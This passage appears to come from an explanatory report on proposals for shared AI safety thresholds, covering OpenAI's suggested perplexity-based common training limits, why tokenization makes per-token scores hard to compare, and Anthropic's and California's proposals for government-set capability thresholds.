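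OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 comes closest to a shared numerical threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Companies would agree not to exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, where a lower number means better predictions. The score for OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4 and below 0.8 more recently. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

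Companies can't simply compare their perplexity scores, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower.

For example, suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total prediction error of 180. If the first company's software splits the passage into 200 tokens, its model's error per token is 180 ÷ 200 = 0.90. If the second company's software splits it into 240 tokens, its model's error per token is 180 ÷ 240 = 0.75. Under a common rule to stop when the error per token fell below 0.80, only the second company would have to stop, although the two models predict the passage equally well.

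Companies could avoid this by using the same passages and dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokens. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft has shown that such a comparison is possible. It ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI.

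Even a perfectly comparable score would not match up the existing labels. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. Between those releases, OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology. A limit at that level of perplexity would have put the two models in the same group, but OpenAI's biology label separates them.

The main reason is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so it misses later gains in ability. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges another difficulty. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability. A company only 0.02 away from a limit might therefore be much further from it in ability than it appears.

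Perplexity could still be useful as a common trigger for testing. If every developer had to run a certain set of tests when a model reached a given score, they would at least examine their models at comparable stages. High, CB-1 (Anthropic's threshold for known weapons) and the CCLs would continue to describe particular dangers. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman hoped discussions about perplexity could contribute to the standards promised under the White House accord.

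### Thresholds set by government

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for limits that companies would not choose alone. On 30 November 2026 he proposed federal legislation with five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the last as mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before developing their models further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that a model's training or use could be blocked if its capabilities exceeded certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

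Amodei and OpenAI both propose making better safeguards a condition for more capable models. Amodei wants a law to enforce this, while OpenAI's Pachocki proposes an industry standard. A law could apply to a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but Congress would have to pass it first.

California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to strengthen the state's AI laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), under the recommendations the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all developers. Companies would also need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI.

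If the state wrote capability thresholds into those standards, all three companies would have to apply the same ones in California, even if their own frameworks used different names for them. The state would then have to make decisions that each company now makes for itself, such as which baseline to use and how much evidence to require. The standards could instead cover only testing and safeguards, which would leave the companies' thresholds unchanged.
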